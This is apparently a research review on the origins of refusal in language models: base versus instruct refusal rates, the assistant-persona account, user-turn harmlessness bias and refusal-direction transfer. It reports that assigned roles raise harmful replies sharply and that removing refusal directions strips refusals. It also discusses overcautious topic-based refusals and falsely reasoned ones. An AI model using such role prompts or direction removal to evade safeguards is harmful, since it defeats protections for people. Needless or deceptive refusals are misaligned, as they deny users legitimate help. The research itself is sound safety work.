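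Chat transcripts in the pretraining data don't affect the claim that refusal is present before post-training, since the model learns from them during pretraining. They do weaken the more interesting claim that ordinary human writing teaches models to refuse. They also blur the distinction between base and instruct models, because a base model trained on thousands of chat transcripts has already had some of what post-training normally provides.

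LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that a base model can refuse without having been trained on ChatGPT transcripts. Meta collected all of the model's web data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other sources, such as books and code, made up a small part of the mixture and are unlikely to have contained ChatGPT-style refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests.

A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that also predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and all of them with Vicuna's system prompt. That prompt describes a chat between a curious user and a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, and doesn't mention harm or refusal.

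The jump from 13% to 100% is hard to interpret. Many of Pythia's refusals were incompetent, like LLaMA 1's, and the model often wrote nonsense. Without a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same system prompt, it's also unclear whether Pythia refused selectively or turned down almost everything.

The team's best guess was that these refusals come from human text online, where people very often say that they can't help because they don't know how. If so, pretraining teaches models a common social response, and some of the apparent caution of older base models is only a statement that they lack the ability to help. The fluent, moral refusals in Qwen and Gemma would then need another source, and chat transcripts are an obvious candidate.

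The two base models that seemed to share a refusal mechanism with their chat versions were the two with suspect data. The third, which had clean data, refused about as often, but chat training seems to have largely replaced its mechanism. With only three models, this pattern could be a coincidence. The results still support two separate conclusions, that human text can teach a model to refuse and that pretraining can build a mechanism that post-training reinforces, but no model in this experiment clearly showed both.

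### Comparing refusal rates across studies

More recent base models can refuse much more often. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests from the GuidedBench set directly to three base models and their instruct versions. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B refused 97.5% of them, so post-training could add at most 2.5 points. The refusal rate was 47.5% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 96.0% for the instruct version. For Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, the rates were 29.5% and 85.5%. Peng and colleagues suggest that modern pretraining includes safety filtering or examples written for safety, which would explain the base models' high refusal rates.

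The table sets these figures beside the other measurements on base models.

| Study | Base model | Harmful requests refused | Requests and prompt format | Scoring | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | LLaMA 1 7B | About half | JailbreakBench; chat format, no system prompt | Opening phrases | Before ChatGPT |
| Kissane and colleagues | LLaMA 1 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B | 48% on average | JailbreakBench; chat formats | Opening phrases | Before ChatGPT for LLaMA 1 only |
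| Follow-up test | Pythia 12B | 13% | "User:" and "Assistant:" labels | Not given | Before ChatGPT |
| Follow-up test | Pythia 12B | 100% | Assistant system prompt | Not given | Before ChatGPT |
| Herring and colleagues | Eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models | 2% to 35% | JailbreakBench; apparently bare questions | Keywords | After ChatGPT |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 100 harmful requests; "User:" and "Assistant:" labels | Opening phrases | After ChatGPT |
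| Peng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | GuidedBench; direct requests | Not given with the rates | After ChatGPT |
| Peng and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | GuidedBench; direct requests | Not given with the rates | After ChatGPT |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | 97.5% | GuidedBench; direct requests | Not given with the rates | After ChatGPT |

Excluding Qwen3.5 and the Pythia test with a system prompt, refusal rates range from 2% to about half. Measurement could account for much of that range. When three teams tested the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, Herring and colleagues found that it refused 4% of harmful requests, Du and colleagues 21%, and Peng and colleagues 47.5%. Since pretraining was the same in all three tests, the differences must come from the choice of requests, the prompt format and the scoring rule, apart from some sampling noise.

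Scoring probably explains only part of the gap. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, phrase matching found 53 of 94 refusals and wrongly counted about four other replies as refusals, so the true number was about 1.6 times the measured one. If the same error applied to Llama 3.1 8B, the 21% that Du and colleagues measured would become about 35%, but the 4% from Herring and colleagues would still be under 7%. These estimates are rough because *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested different models, and the error could be larger for base models.

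Prompt format can have a much larger effect, as the Pythia results show. Herring and colleagues apparently gave their base models bare questions, while Du and colleagues used labels that make it clear an assistant speaks next. This probably explains much of the difference between 4% and 21%, though nobody has tested the same requests with the same scoring in both formats. Peng and colleagues' figure of 47.5% is harder to interpret because they also used a different set of requests.

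Models refuse at different rates even when one team tests them in the same way. Herring and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 20% of requests, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4%. Peng and colleagues found a spread of 68 points among three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. These gaps are too large to be chance, and they point to differences in what the developers put into pretraining.

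The date of the pretraining data is, by itself, a poor predictor of how often a base model refuses. LLaMA 1 and Pythia both predate ChatGPT, yet LLaMA 1 refused about half of harmful requests and Pythia refused 13%. Ministral 3 is newer than Llama 3.1 but refused fewer requests in the same test. If ChatGPT transcripts on the web were the main cause, newer models should consistently refuse more. Deliberate choices by developers, such as adding instruction data, seem a better explanation for an extreme case like Qwen3.5, whose base model refused 97.5% of harmful requests. Without a matching figure for harmless requests, it is unclear how selective that model is.

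The cleanest test would use models whose pretraining data anyone can inspect, but few such models have been tested for refusal. Pythia is one, and Olmo 2 is another. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* tested the 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 on 60 AdvBench requests, with WildGuard judging the responses. The base model refused few of the requests, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. Because a model judged the responses, the base model's low rate is unlikely to come from refusals that a list of phrases would miss.

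That result counts against the idea that any modern web text is enough to make a base model refuse often. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model this small may be too weak to carry on a conversation, and Llama 3.2 1B also refused very little in the tests by Herring and colleagues. The field still lacks a test of a larger base model with open data, using harmful and harmless requests in several formats. Researchers could then search the data for the refusals the model had learned from.

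### Controlling what pretraining teaches, then amplifying it

If models start learning to refuse during pretraining, developers should decide what they learn there. Developers could look for refusals in the pretraining data, including those that other companies' models wrote, choose which to keep, and add their own. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues made from web pages with high harm ratings. In these dialogues, the assistant declines the user's request and briefly explains why it is inappropriate.

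Leaving this to chance can cause problems even when the base model refuses often. If a model has learned to respond "I don't know how" to requests it could fulfill, its refusals give a false reason, and post-training that simply encouraged them could strengthen the habit. Filtering out harmful answers can raise the refusal rate, as in the example with 100 requests, but a filter that also removed harmless discussion of dangerous subjects could teach the model to refuse requests based on topic alone.

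The second half of the advice is to amplify, and it matters what developers amplify. A simple model of refusal makes the choice clear:

log-odds of refusing = b + g × h

Here h is how harmful the request appears inside the model, g is how strongly that affects the reply, and b is the model's general reluctance to answer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Du and colleagues measured refusal rates of 1% on harmless requests and 21% on harmful ones in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If h is 0 for all harmless requests and 1 for all harmful ones, and requests of the same kind are treated as alike, these rates give b = −4.6 and g = 3.3.

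The instruct model refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Post-training could reach 98% by adding 5.2 to b alone, but the model would then refuse about 65% of harmless requests. Raising g from 3.3 to 8.5 would also reach 98% and would leave the harmless rate at 1%, so the instruct model's training looks much more like an increase in g. The numbers are approximate because real requests vary in how harmful they appear, but the calculation shows why it isn't enough to make the base model refuse more. Training has to strengthen the link between harm and refusal, which means including harmless requests that the model should answer.

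Developers who follow this approach would also need to test the base model in the format that users will see. For Llama 3.1 8B, published measurements of the base model's refusal rate range from 4% to 47.5%, and a developer relying on the lower figure would conclude that there was almost no refusal to amplify.

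## The view that refusal belongs to the assistant character

A base model predicts what many kinds of speaker would write next. Some of those speakers, such as doctors and librarians, help strangers but turn down requests that would hurt someone. In this view, a chat model refuses because post-training has made a speaker of this kind the default. This combines parts of the other two views, since pretraining supplies the character and post-training selects it. Refusal is also thought to come with the rest of the character, so a model that takes on a different character should refuse differently, and training that changes the character should change refusal even if the training data contains no refusals.

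### From simulated speakers to one assistant

Researchers can get a rough assistant out of a base model with a prompt alone. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues gave a base model a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, and the model then wrote the assistant's next reply. The model's weights stayed the same, so any caution in the replies had to come from pretraining and the prompt.

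In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, explained such prompts by describing a model that has learned to predict text as a simulator. The speakers in its output can have goals that the simulator lacks, and the same model will write a smuggler or a nurse, depending on the prompt. In the blog post *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander applied this idea to ChatGPT. He had assumed that training had turned ChatGPT from a simulator into an agent with a goal of being helpful, but came to think that it still only simulates. Punishing it for bad characters, he thought, had left it with a single good one, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

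Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, advised developers in the 2025 essay *the void* and the discussion that followed to write the assistant as someone who deserves trust, and then to treat him that way. The same writer advised against teaching the assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, since that describes the simulator and not the character. A related complaint in *LLMs roleplay characters* is that most companies specify how the assistant should behave, including what it must be unwilling to say, but leave the base model to work out what kind of person would act that way.

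The most developed version of this view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name the idea and collect evidence for it, though they don't claim to have originated it. On their account, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over characters, or personas, including many hypotheses about what an "Assistant" in a dialogue is like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that predict its reply and reducing the weight of those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further.

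Applied to refusal, this makes the model's behaviour an average over characters:

P(refuse | request, context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(refuse | request, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has only two candidate characters for the assistant. The conscientious one refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time, and the careless one refuses it 5% of the time. If the conscientious character starts with a probability of 10%, the model refuses 14% of the time. Each training example of a refusal multiplies the odds of that character by 95/5, or 19. Two examples raise its probability from 10% to 98%, and the model then refuses 93% of the time, although neither character has changed.

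Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates such a distribution, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, and they leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the character explains.

Much of the evidence for this view is that chat models reuse internal features from pretraining. For example, a feature that responds to stories about people hiding their thoughts also becomes active when Claude withholds information. But refusal may be an exception. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of features (under 1% in one study) appeared only in post-trained models, and these features often relate to refusal. The argument from reuse is therefore weaker for refusal than for most traits.

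### The Assistant Axis in base models

If post-training selects a character that pretraining supplied, the base model should contain some trace of it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three instruct models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and then answer the same questions as themselves. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default replies and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while bard and ghost are near the other.

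The team then took this direction from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They supplied openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each at every steering strength. Steering towards the assistant made the speakers more likely to have supportive professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and to call themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose became much rarer in both models. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant draws mainly on helpful, harmless human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

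This experiment is good evidence that the base models could already produce a helpful character. It provides little evidence about refusal, because the speakers only described themselves and nobody asked them for anything harmful. A friendly consultant might refuse to help with fraud, but the experiment didn't test this.

When Lu and colleagues asked three instruct models harmful questions directly, the models gave harmful replies between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When a prompt first assigned the model a role that was likely to comply, the rates were between 65.3% and 88.5%. The dataset's creators picked roles for that purpose, so these figures don't describe ordinary role-play, but they show that refusal can depend heavily on the role the model is playing. The kind of character also matters, since models gave more harmful replies after playing a demon than after playing an angel, even though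 the two are about equally far from the assistant on the axis.

Steering the models back towards the assistant made harmful replies much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Most of the improvement came from harmless answers. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. The axis therefore seems to represent harmlessness in general, with refusal as one possible form of it.

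### A coin flip on the user's turn

If refusal belonged only to the assistant, it should have no influence when the model writes another speaker's words. A chat model can predict the user's words, but standard post-training doesn't directly train it to do so, because developers calculate the loss only on the assistant's text. A post-trained model should therefore be about as neutral as its base model on the user's turn.

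Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished message from a user. The user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, explains that a coin flip will decide which one the assistant must do, and starts to report the result, but the text stops just before "heads" or "tails". The next word is still part of the user's message, and nothing in the message makes either side more likely. In one version, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave the side assigned to the harmless task a much higher probability on average, whereas its base model typically stayed around 50%.

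Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on 13 pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks made 100 pairs, and each pair appeared in four arrangements, so that a general preference for "heads" or for the task listed first would cancel out. The score is the average over all 400 items of a simple difference:

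bias = P(harmless task's side) − P(harmful task's side)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so an even split scores 0 and complete certainty about the harmless side scores 1. The base models stayed near 0 at every size, except for a mild lean in Qwen2.5 72B. Most instruct models favoured the harmless side, some strongly.

| Instruct model | Bias | Probability of the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% |
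| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% |

The bias generally grew with size, though Qwen2.5 14B scored higher than the 32B version. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful side, which Nguyen couldn't explain. Qwen2.5 72B, the only base model with a noticeable bias, was also the base model that refused most often in the tests by Herring and colleagues. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if its pretraining data already contained many assistant dialogues.

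Nguyen tested whether the bias comes from the assistant's character by using models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice in a single field. The training targeted only the assistant's replies, and the users in the data made ordinary requests, but it still changed what the models predicted on the user's turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias fell to −0.14 after training on advice about extreme sports and to −0.17 after training on risky financial advice. In the larger Qwen models, the bias shrank but stayed positive.

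Nguyen also asked six instruct models, this time as the assistant, which task in each pair they would prefer. The more strongly a model preferred the harmless task, the more it tended to favour that task's side of the coin, with a correlation of 0.46 across all pairs. This supports the view less strongly than the fine-tuning result does, because both measures could depend only on how harmful a task looks, with no character involved.

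The bias also depended on the training stage. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was 0.10 in the base model, barely changed during supervised fine-tuning, and rose to 0.40 with preference optimisation. The parallel "Think" model, which the Allen Institute trained for long reasoning, stayed near the base level throughout. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat replies. So ranking the assistant's conduct seems to matter more than the training method.

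Pretraining did give the Olmo base model some internal preference for the harmless task, though little of it reached the model's predictions. Nguyen estimated what the model would have predicted at each layer and found that its bias reached 0.31 late in the network before the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning removed much of this internal bias, and preference optimisation then produced a larger one that persisted to the output.

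### A bounded character or a trait that has spread

In the models with a large bias, something that post-training taught the assistant also affects what the models predict a user will write. The results therefore rule out a strictly bounded assistant character in these models.

These results don't show that refusal itself has spread to the same extent. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all harmful requests in the test by Du and colleagues, yet it remained close to neutral on the user's turn. Nguyen measured a preference between tasks and gave no refusal rates, so it is also unclear whether models with a larger bias refuse more reliably. The evidence best fits a general lean away from harm that has spread further in some models than in others.

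The spread has two possible explanations. The assistant's traits may leak into the other speakers that the model simulates, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", or post-training may have changed the predictor itself, so that the character is no longer separable from the model. Nguyen's results fit both explanations.

Claude's behaviour outside chats is similarly mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued with the file data of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about producing a biological weapon, it changed the subject every time, although no assistant was speaking. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training might add something like a content filter to everything a model writes. For the most dangerous material,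 such a filter describes the behaviour at least as well as a character who declines.

### Predictions, and the risk of fitting any result

The character view predicts that describing a polite, helpful assistant should make a base model refuse more, even if the description never mentions refusing. The other two views don't need to predict this. Pythia refused much more often under an assistant prompt, which fits the prediction, although it may have refused harmless requests just as often.

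The view also predicts that bad conduct in one area will affect conduct in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* builds on the finding that GPT-4o gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on insecure code, and it identifies features for a "misaligned persona" inside the model. Marks and colleagues point out that the most influential of these features also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. If refusal were a separate mechanism that post-training built from examples of declining, there would be no obvious reason for training on insecure code to produce malice. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of such training cannot be the whole explanation.

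In the comments on *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that most of the evidence would have seemed to support the theory just as well if the results had been the opposite. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. The post's author replied that the training examples look egregious or malicious, and that the right comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. The reader conceded that it was harder to explain away another case, where a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it were the 19th century, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

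The objection applies to refusal too. If a base model refuses, a proponent can point to the cautious speakers in its pretraining data, and if it doesn't, they can say some other speaker was more likely in that context. They can also interpret a preference that stays on the assistant's turn as a sign of a bounded character, and one that appears on the user's turn as having leaked. The view is testable only if researchers decide beforehand which character a model is playing and what that character would refuse. As a step toward this, Nguyen proposes training models into distinct characters and checking whether the bias on the user's turn follows the character.

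The assistant's character is also less useful for predicting what a model will refuse if that character is inconsistent, and this may be a growing problem. In April 2026, nostalgebraist posted some "subjective observations" that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

### Shaping the character instead of listing topics

Developers who accept this view would spend less effort on refusals for individual topics and more on the assistant's general conduct. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers ask what sort of person would give each training reply, as well as whether they want that reply. Their example is a model that has to keep its system prompt private. The model could deny having a system prompt or say that it can't disclose the prompt. Both replies protect the prompt, but the first is a lie, and training on it should make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

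The same reasoning applies to safety refusals. Rewarding a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process would be evidence that the assistant is timid or inattentive. A developer could instead use many kinds of conversation to train the assistant to be honest about why it declines and to help with sensitive but legitimate requests. Marks and colleagues would also add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. The hope is that an assistant with these traits will make sensible decisions about topics nobody thought to list. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a base model on refusals for a few topics and another on an equal amount of varied good conduct, then compare how selectively the two refuse requests on topics neither had seen.

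*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the character account as roughly true of current models but doubts it will hold for much more capable ones, because large-scale reinforcement learning could change their values in ways that no human character would change. Marks and colleagues also think much more post-training could produce behaviour that no character explains. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making their account noticeably less useful.

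A more immediate problem is that a model whose refusals depend on its character may stop refusing when it leaves that character. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about the model's own nature, moved models away from the assistant character even when nobody was trying to move them. Keeping activations within the assistant's usual range reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The spread that Nguyen measured could help, because a lean away from harm that persists on the user's turn may depend less on the model staying in character. Developers might want such a safeguard for the gravest harms and rely on the character's judgment for the rest.

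## Whether base and instruct models refuse by the same mechanism

Researchers have tested the same models and reached opposite conclusions about whether base and instruct models refuse by the same mechanism. In 2024, experiments on the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B showed that a refusal direction from the chat model also controls refusal in the base model, which suggested a shared mechanism. Du and colleagues later tested the same two pairs, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

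The results conflict much less than the conclusions do. The argument that the two models share a mechanism relied mostly on backward transfer, from the chat model to the base model. Du and colleagues measured forward transfer, from the base model to its post-trained versions, and transfer can work in one direction but fail in the other.

### Forward transfer in Llama 3.1 8B

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 128 harmful requests from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. The instruct version is Meta's. The SFT version is Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from the same base model on its own data, so it is not an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model.

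The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models. The same team found very similar truthfulness directions in all three versions, so the low similarity for refusal isn't simply a result of comparing a base model with its descendants. They computed the truthfulness directions as the difference in mean activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy on statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for one built from the instruct model's own direction. The base direction was also about as good as the instruct model's own at flipping the instruct model's answers between "true" and "false".

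To test refusal, the team removed directions while the models responded to 100 harmful requests and added them while the models responded to 100 harmless ones. The table shows the share of requests refused, including results for Qwen and Gemma from the paper's appendix.

| Steered model | Harmful: unmodified | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base direction removed | Harmless: unmodified | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
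|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Forward transfer clearly failed in Llama's instruct model. The instruct model still refused 95% of harmful requests with the base model's direction removed, but only 1% with its own direction removed. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests.

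The SFT model fits this account less well. Adding the same base-model direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues call this case abnormal and suggest that the SFT model has a stronger general tendency to refuse, which preference optimisation reduced in the instruct model. But different developers trained these models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

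The removal result for the SFT model is also less informative than it looks. Removing the base direction had no effect, but even removing the SFT model's own direction only lowered refusals from 99% to 79%. When Du and colleagues removed the SFT direction from the instruct model, refusals fell from 98% to 36%. The result of a transfer test evidently depends on the receiving model as well as the direction.

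The paper gives that last result too little attention. Two developers separately post-trained the same base model, and adding a direction from one developer's model to the other's instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests. Perhaps the base model constrains which direction comes to control refusal, even though its own difference in means doesn't reveal that direction. Or perhaps both developers trained on similar refusals. One could find out by post-training a base model twice, with refusals that differ as much as possible in wording and subject, and testing whether a direction from one version works in the other.

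### What the base direction represents

It is doubtful that the base direction in Llama captures the base model's refusal mechanism, which has to be identified before asking whether it survives post-training. Removing the direction from the base model only reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%, and a difference of four requests out of 100 is well within chance.

So the base model didn't noticeably rely on this direction to refuse. The direction may represent harm, or just the topics and phrasing that distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts. If so, its failure in the instruct model isn't evidence that post-training replaced the base model's refusal mechanism, because the direction never captured that mechanism.

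Adding the direction still made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests. That is nearly three times its refusal rate on harmful requests without steering, so steering probably does something that a harmful request doesn't do by itself. The scoring may also overcount refusals, because Du and colleagues counted as a refusal any reply that opened with a listed phrase, including "I don't". A reply such as "I don't know how to do that" would have counted, and LLaMA 1 often gave replies of that kind under steering.

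*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes adding random directions as a control, to check that a rise in refusals comes from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the activations in general. Du and colleagues give no such figures for refusal, though they would help here. I would be surprised if adding a random direction produced 59% refusals, but it might account for some of them.

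### Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5

The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 avoid part of this problem, because the 2024 experiments showed that they rely on a refusal direction. Du and colleagues conclude that neither model's base direction can successfully steer its post-trained version. That conclusion is fair for Gemma, where removing the base direction lowered refusals by 11 points, compared with 98 for the instruct model's own direction.

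The conclusion doesn't match the numbers for Qwen. Removing the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals by 72 points, almost nine tenths of the 81-point cut from removing the chat model's own direction. Backward transfer also worked in this pair, so Qwen 1.5 is the best available case of a shared mechanism.

In Qwen, adding the base direction raised refusals of harmless requests by 24 points, compared with 65 for the instruct direction. Length may explain the difference. The effect of removing a direction depends only on which way it points, but adding a longer vector changes the activations more. Du and colleagues added each direction at its measured length, while the 2024 experiments adjusted the strength. A base direction that pointed the right way but was too short would work well when removed and poorly when added. Length can't explain the results for Gemma or Llama's instruct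 model, where removal also failed.

Qwen's better transfer may be due to its prompts, which were the best matched of the three pairs because its base model could use much the same chat format as its chat model. It may also be due to Alibaba's use of instruction data in pretraining, and three pairs aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### How transfer can work in only one direction

One-way transfer also occurs with factual knowledge. When Du and colleagues copied activations carrying such knowledge from the base model to the post-trained model, the transfer almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They inferred that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Refusal in Gemma shows the opposite pattern, transferring from the post-trained model to the base model but not the other way.

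As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the base and instruct models both refuse whenever the first is above 3. The second might stand for the topic. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models, while harmful requests average (1, 6) in the base model and (6, 0) in the instruct model. The base direction is then (1, 6) and the instruct direction is (6, 0), so their cosine similarity is about 0.16, as in the earlier example.

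| Model and request | Intervention | Activation afterwards | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmless | Add instruct direction | (6, 0) | Refuses |
| Instruct, harmless | Add base direction | (1, 6) | Answers |
| Instruct, harmful | Remove instruct direction | (0, 0) | Answers |
| Instruct, harmful | Remove base direction | (5.8, −1.0) | Refuses |

Both models turn activations into refusals by the same rule, even though backward transfer succeeds and forward transfer fails. Post-training has changed only how a harmful request affects the activations, raising the first number from 1 to 6.

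The example also reproduces the puzzle about the base model's own refusals. Individual requests vary around the average, so the base model will refuse a few harmful ones, such as one at (5, 6). Removing the base direction moves that request to (3.9, −0.6), where the model still refuses, but removing the instruct direction instead moves it to (0, 6), where the model answers.

A lower threshold could explain the SFT model's behavior. If it refused whenever the first number was above 0.5, adding the base direction would make it refuse, but it would still answer ordinary harmless requests, which are at 0. Du and colleagues suggest roughly this explanation. But the example also predicts that adding the base direction once won't make the base model refuse a typical harmless request, and in Llama it often did.

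### What each measure can miss

The toy models fail the forward test even though they share a rule for refusing, so a failed forward transfer doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. A successful backward transfer doesn't show that they are the same, either. Qi and colleagues found that base models usually finish a refusal once it has begun, so an instruct direction that just makes the words "I can't" more likely could push any base model that knows the phrase into a refusal, even one that had never connected refusing with harm. Removing a direction is a harder test to pass by accident, but this kind of direction could pass that too.

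A small cosine similarity can still be well above chance, as with Olmo 3, so it has to be compared with the values expected for random directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers, gives the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between random directions in d dimensions as 1/√d. This is about 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a cosine of 0.1 would be about six standard deviations above chance.

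Even within one model, two estimates of the same direction can have a cosine well below 1. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared directions for emotions built from two separate groups of speakers. The two directions for anger had a cosine of only 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. A comparison of base and instruct models should therefore also compare refusal directions built from separate halves of the requests within each model. If the two directions in the base model had a cosine of only 0.65, a cosine of 0.5 between the base and instruct directions would be fairly high.

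A direction can also depend on where in the network researchers take it from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found that directions for the same behaviour mostly agreed closely across different sets of questions, but one taken much earlier in the network matched none of the others. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from the most effective location in each model, which was at a different prompt token in each version of Llama. They took truthfulness directions from the same token of identical text. This difference in method may explain some of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal.

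Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of directions that two methods had extracted from the same model for the same trait. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two directions in each pair had similar effects on the model's behaviour. This is informative only if both directions have a sizeable effect, since two directions with no effect would also look alike. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several directions can control refusal within one chat model, and that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Finding different refusal directions in the base and instruct models is therefore weak evidence that post-training built a new mechanism.

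### What a stronger test would need

"The same mechanism" should mean that the same parts of the network do the same job in both models, and that both models rely on them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this for a simpler ability, keeping track of objects, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave LLaMA 1 7B a list of which object was in which of seven boxes, then asked it to name the contents of one box. The model was just as accurate when only 72 of its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, worked normally and the others contributed only their average output.

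They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The heads recovered 97% of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna, and 89% and 88% in two models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of the same size scored almost nothing. The heads also had the same roles in every version, and copying one group's activations from the arithmetic models into the base model raised its accuracy to theirs. Fine-tuning did change the mechanism, since the arithmetic models used about 175 heads, including most of the original 72. But these results show what stayed and what changed far more specifically than a cosine similarity can.

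*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning a model to identify who receives something in a sentence strengthened the heads that already performed the task. Both results illustrate what evidence for "strengthened" would look like. They don't show what happens with refusal, which depends on a judgement about the request and which post-training changes much more than it changes object tracking.

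To test whether base and instruct models refuse by the same mechanism, researchers would need to check whether the components behind a base model's refusals also account for most of the instruct model's refusals, and whether they respond to the same requests. Comparing lists of components wouldn't be enough, because Yu and colleagues found that repeated searches of a single checkpoint can return quite different sets. Researchers would have to swap activations between the models, in both directions, and see what changes.

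As a model reads a prompt, it stores information about each token for use in writing the reply. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned a model to show certain behaviours, then let the original model write replies using the fine-tuned model's stored information, and the reverse. This tests separately whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour and whether the fine-tuned model relies on it, two questions that transfer studies often treat as one.

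Loos and Eberle fine-tuned models on 12 tasks, one of which was refusing harmless requests. The original model generally refused too when given information from the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given information from the original. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that light fine-tuning of this kind activates behaviour that the original model can already express.

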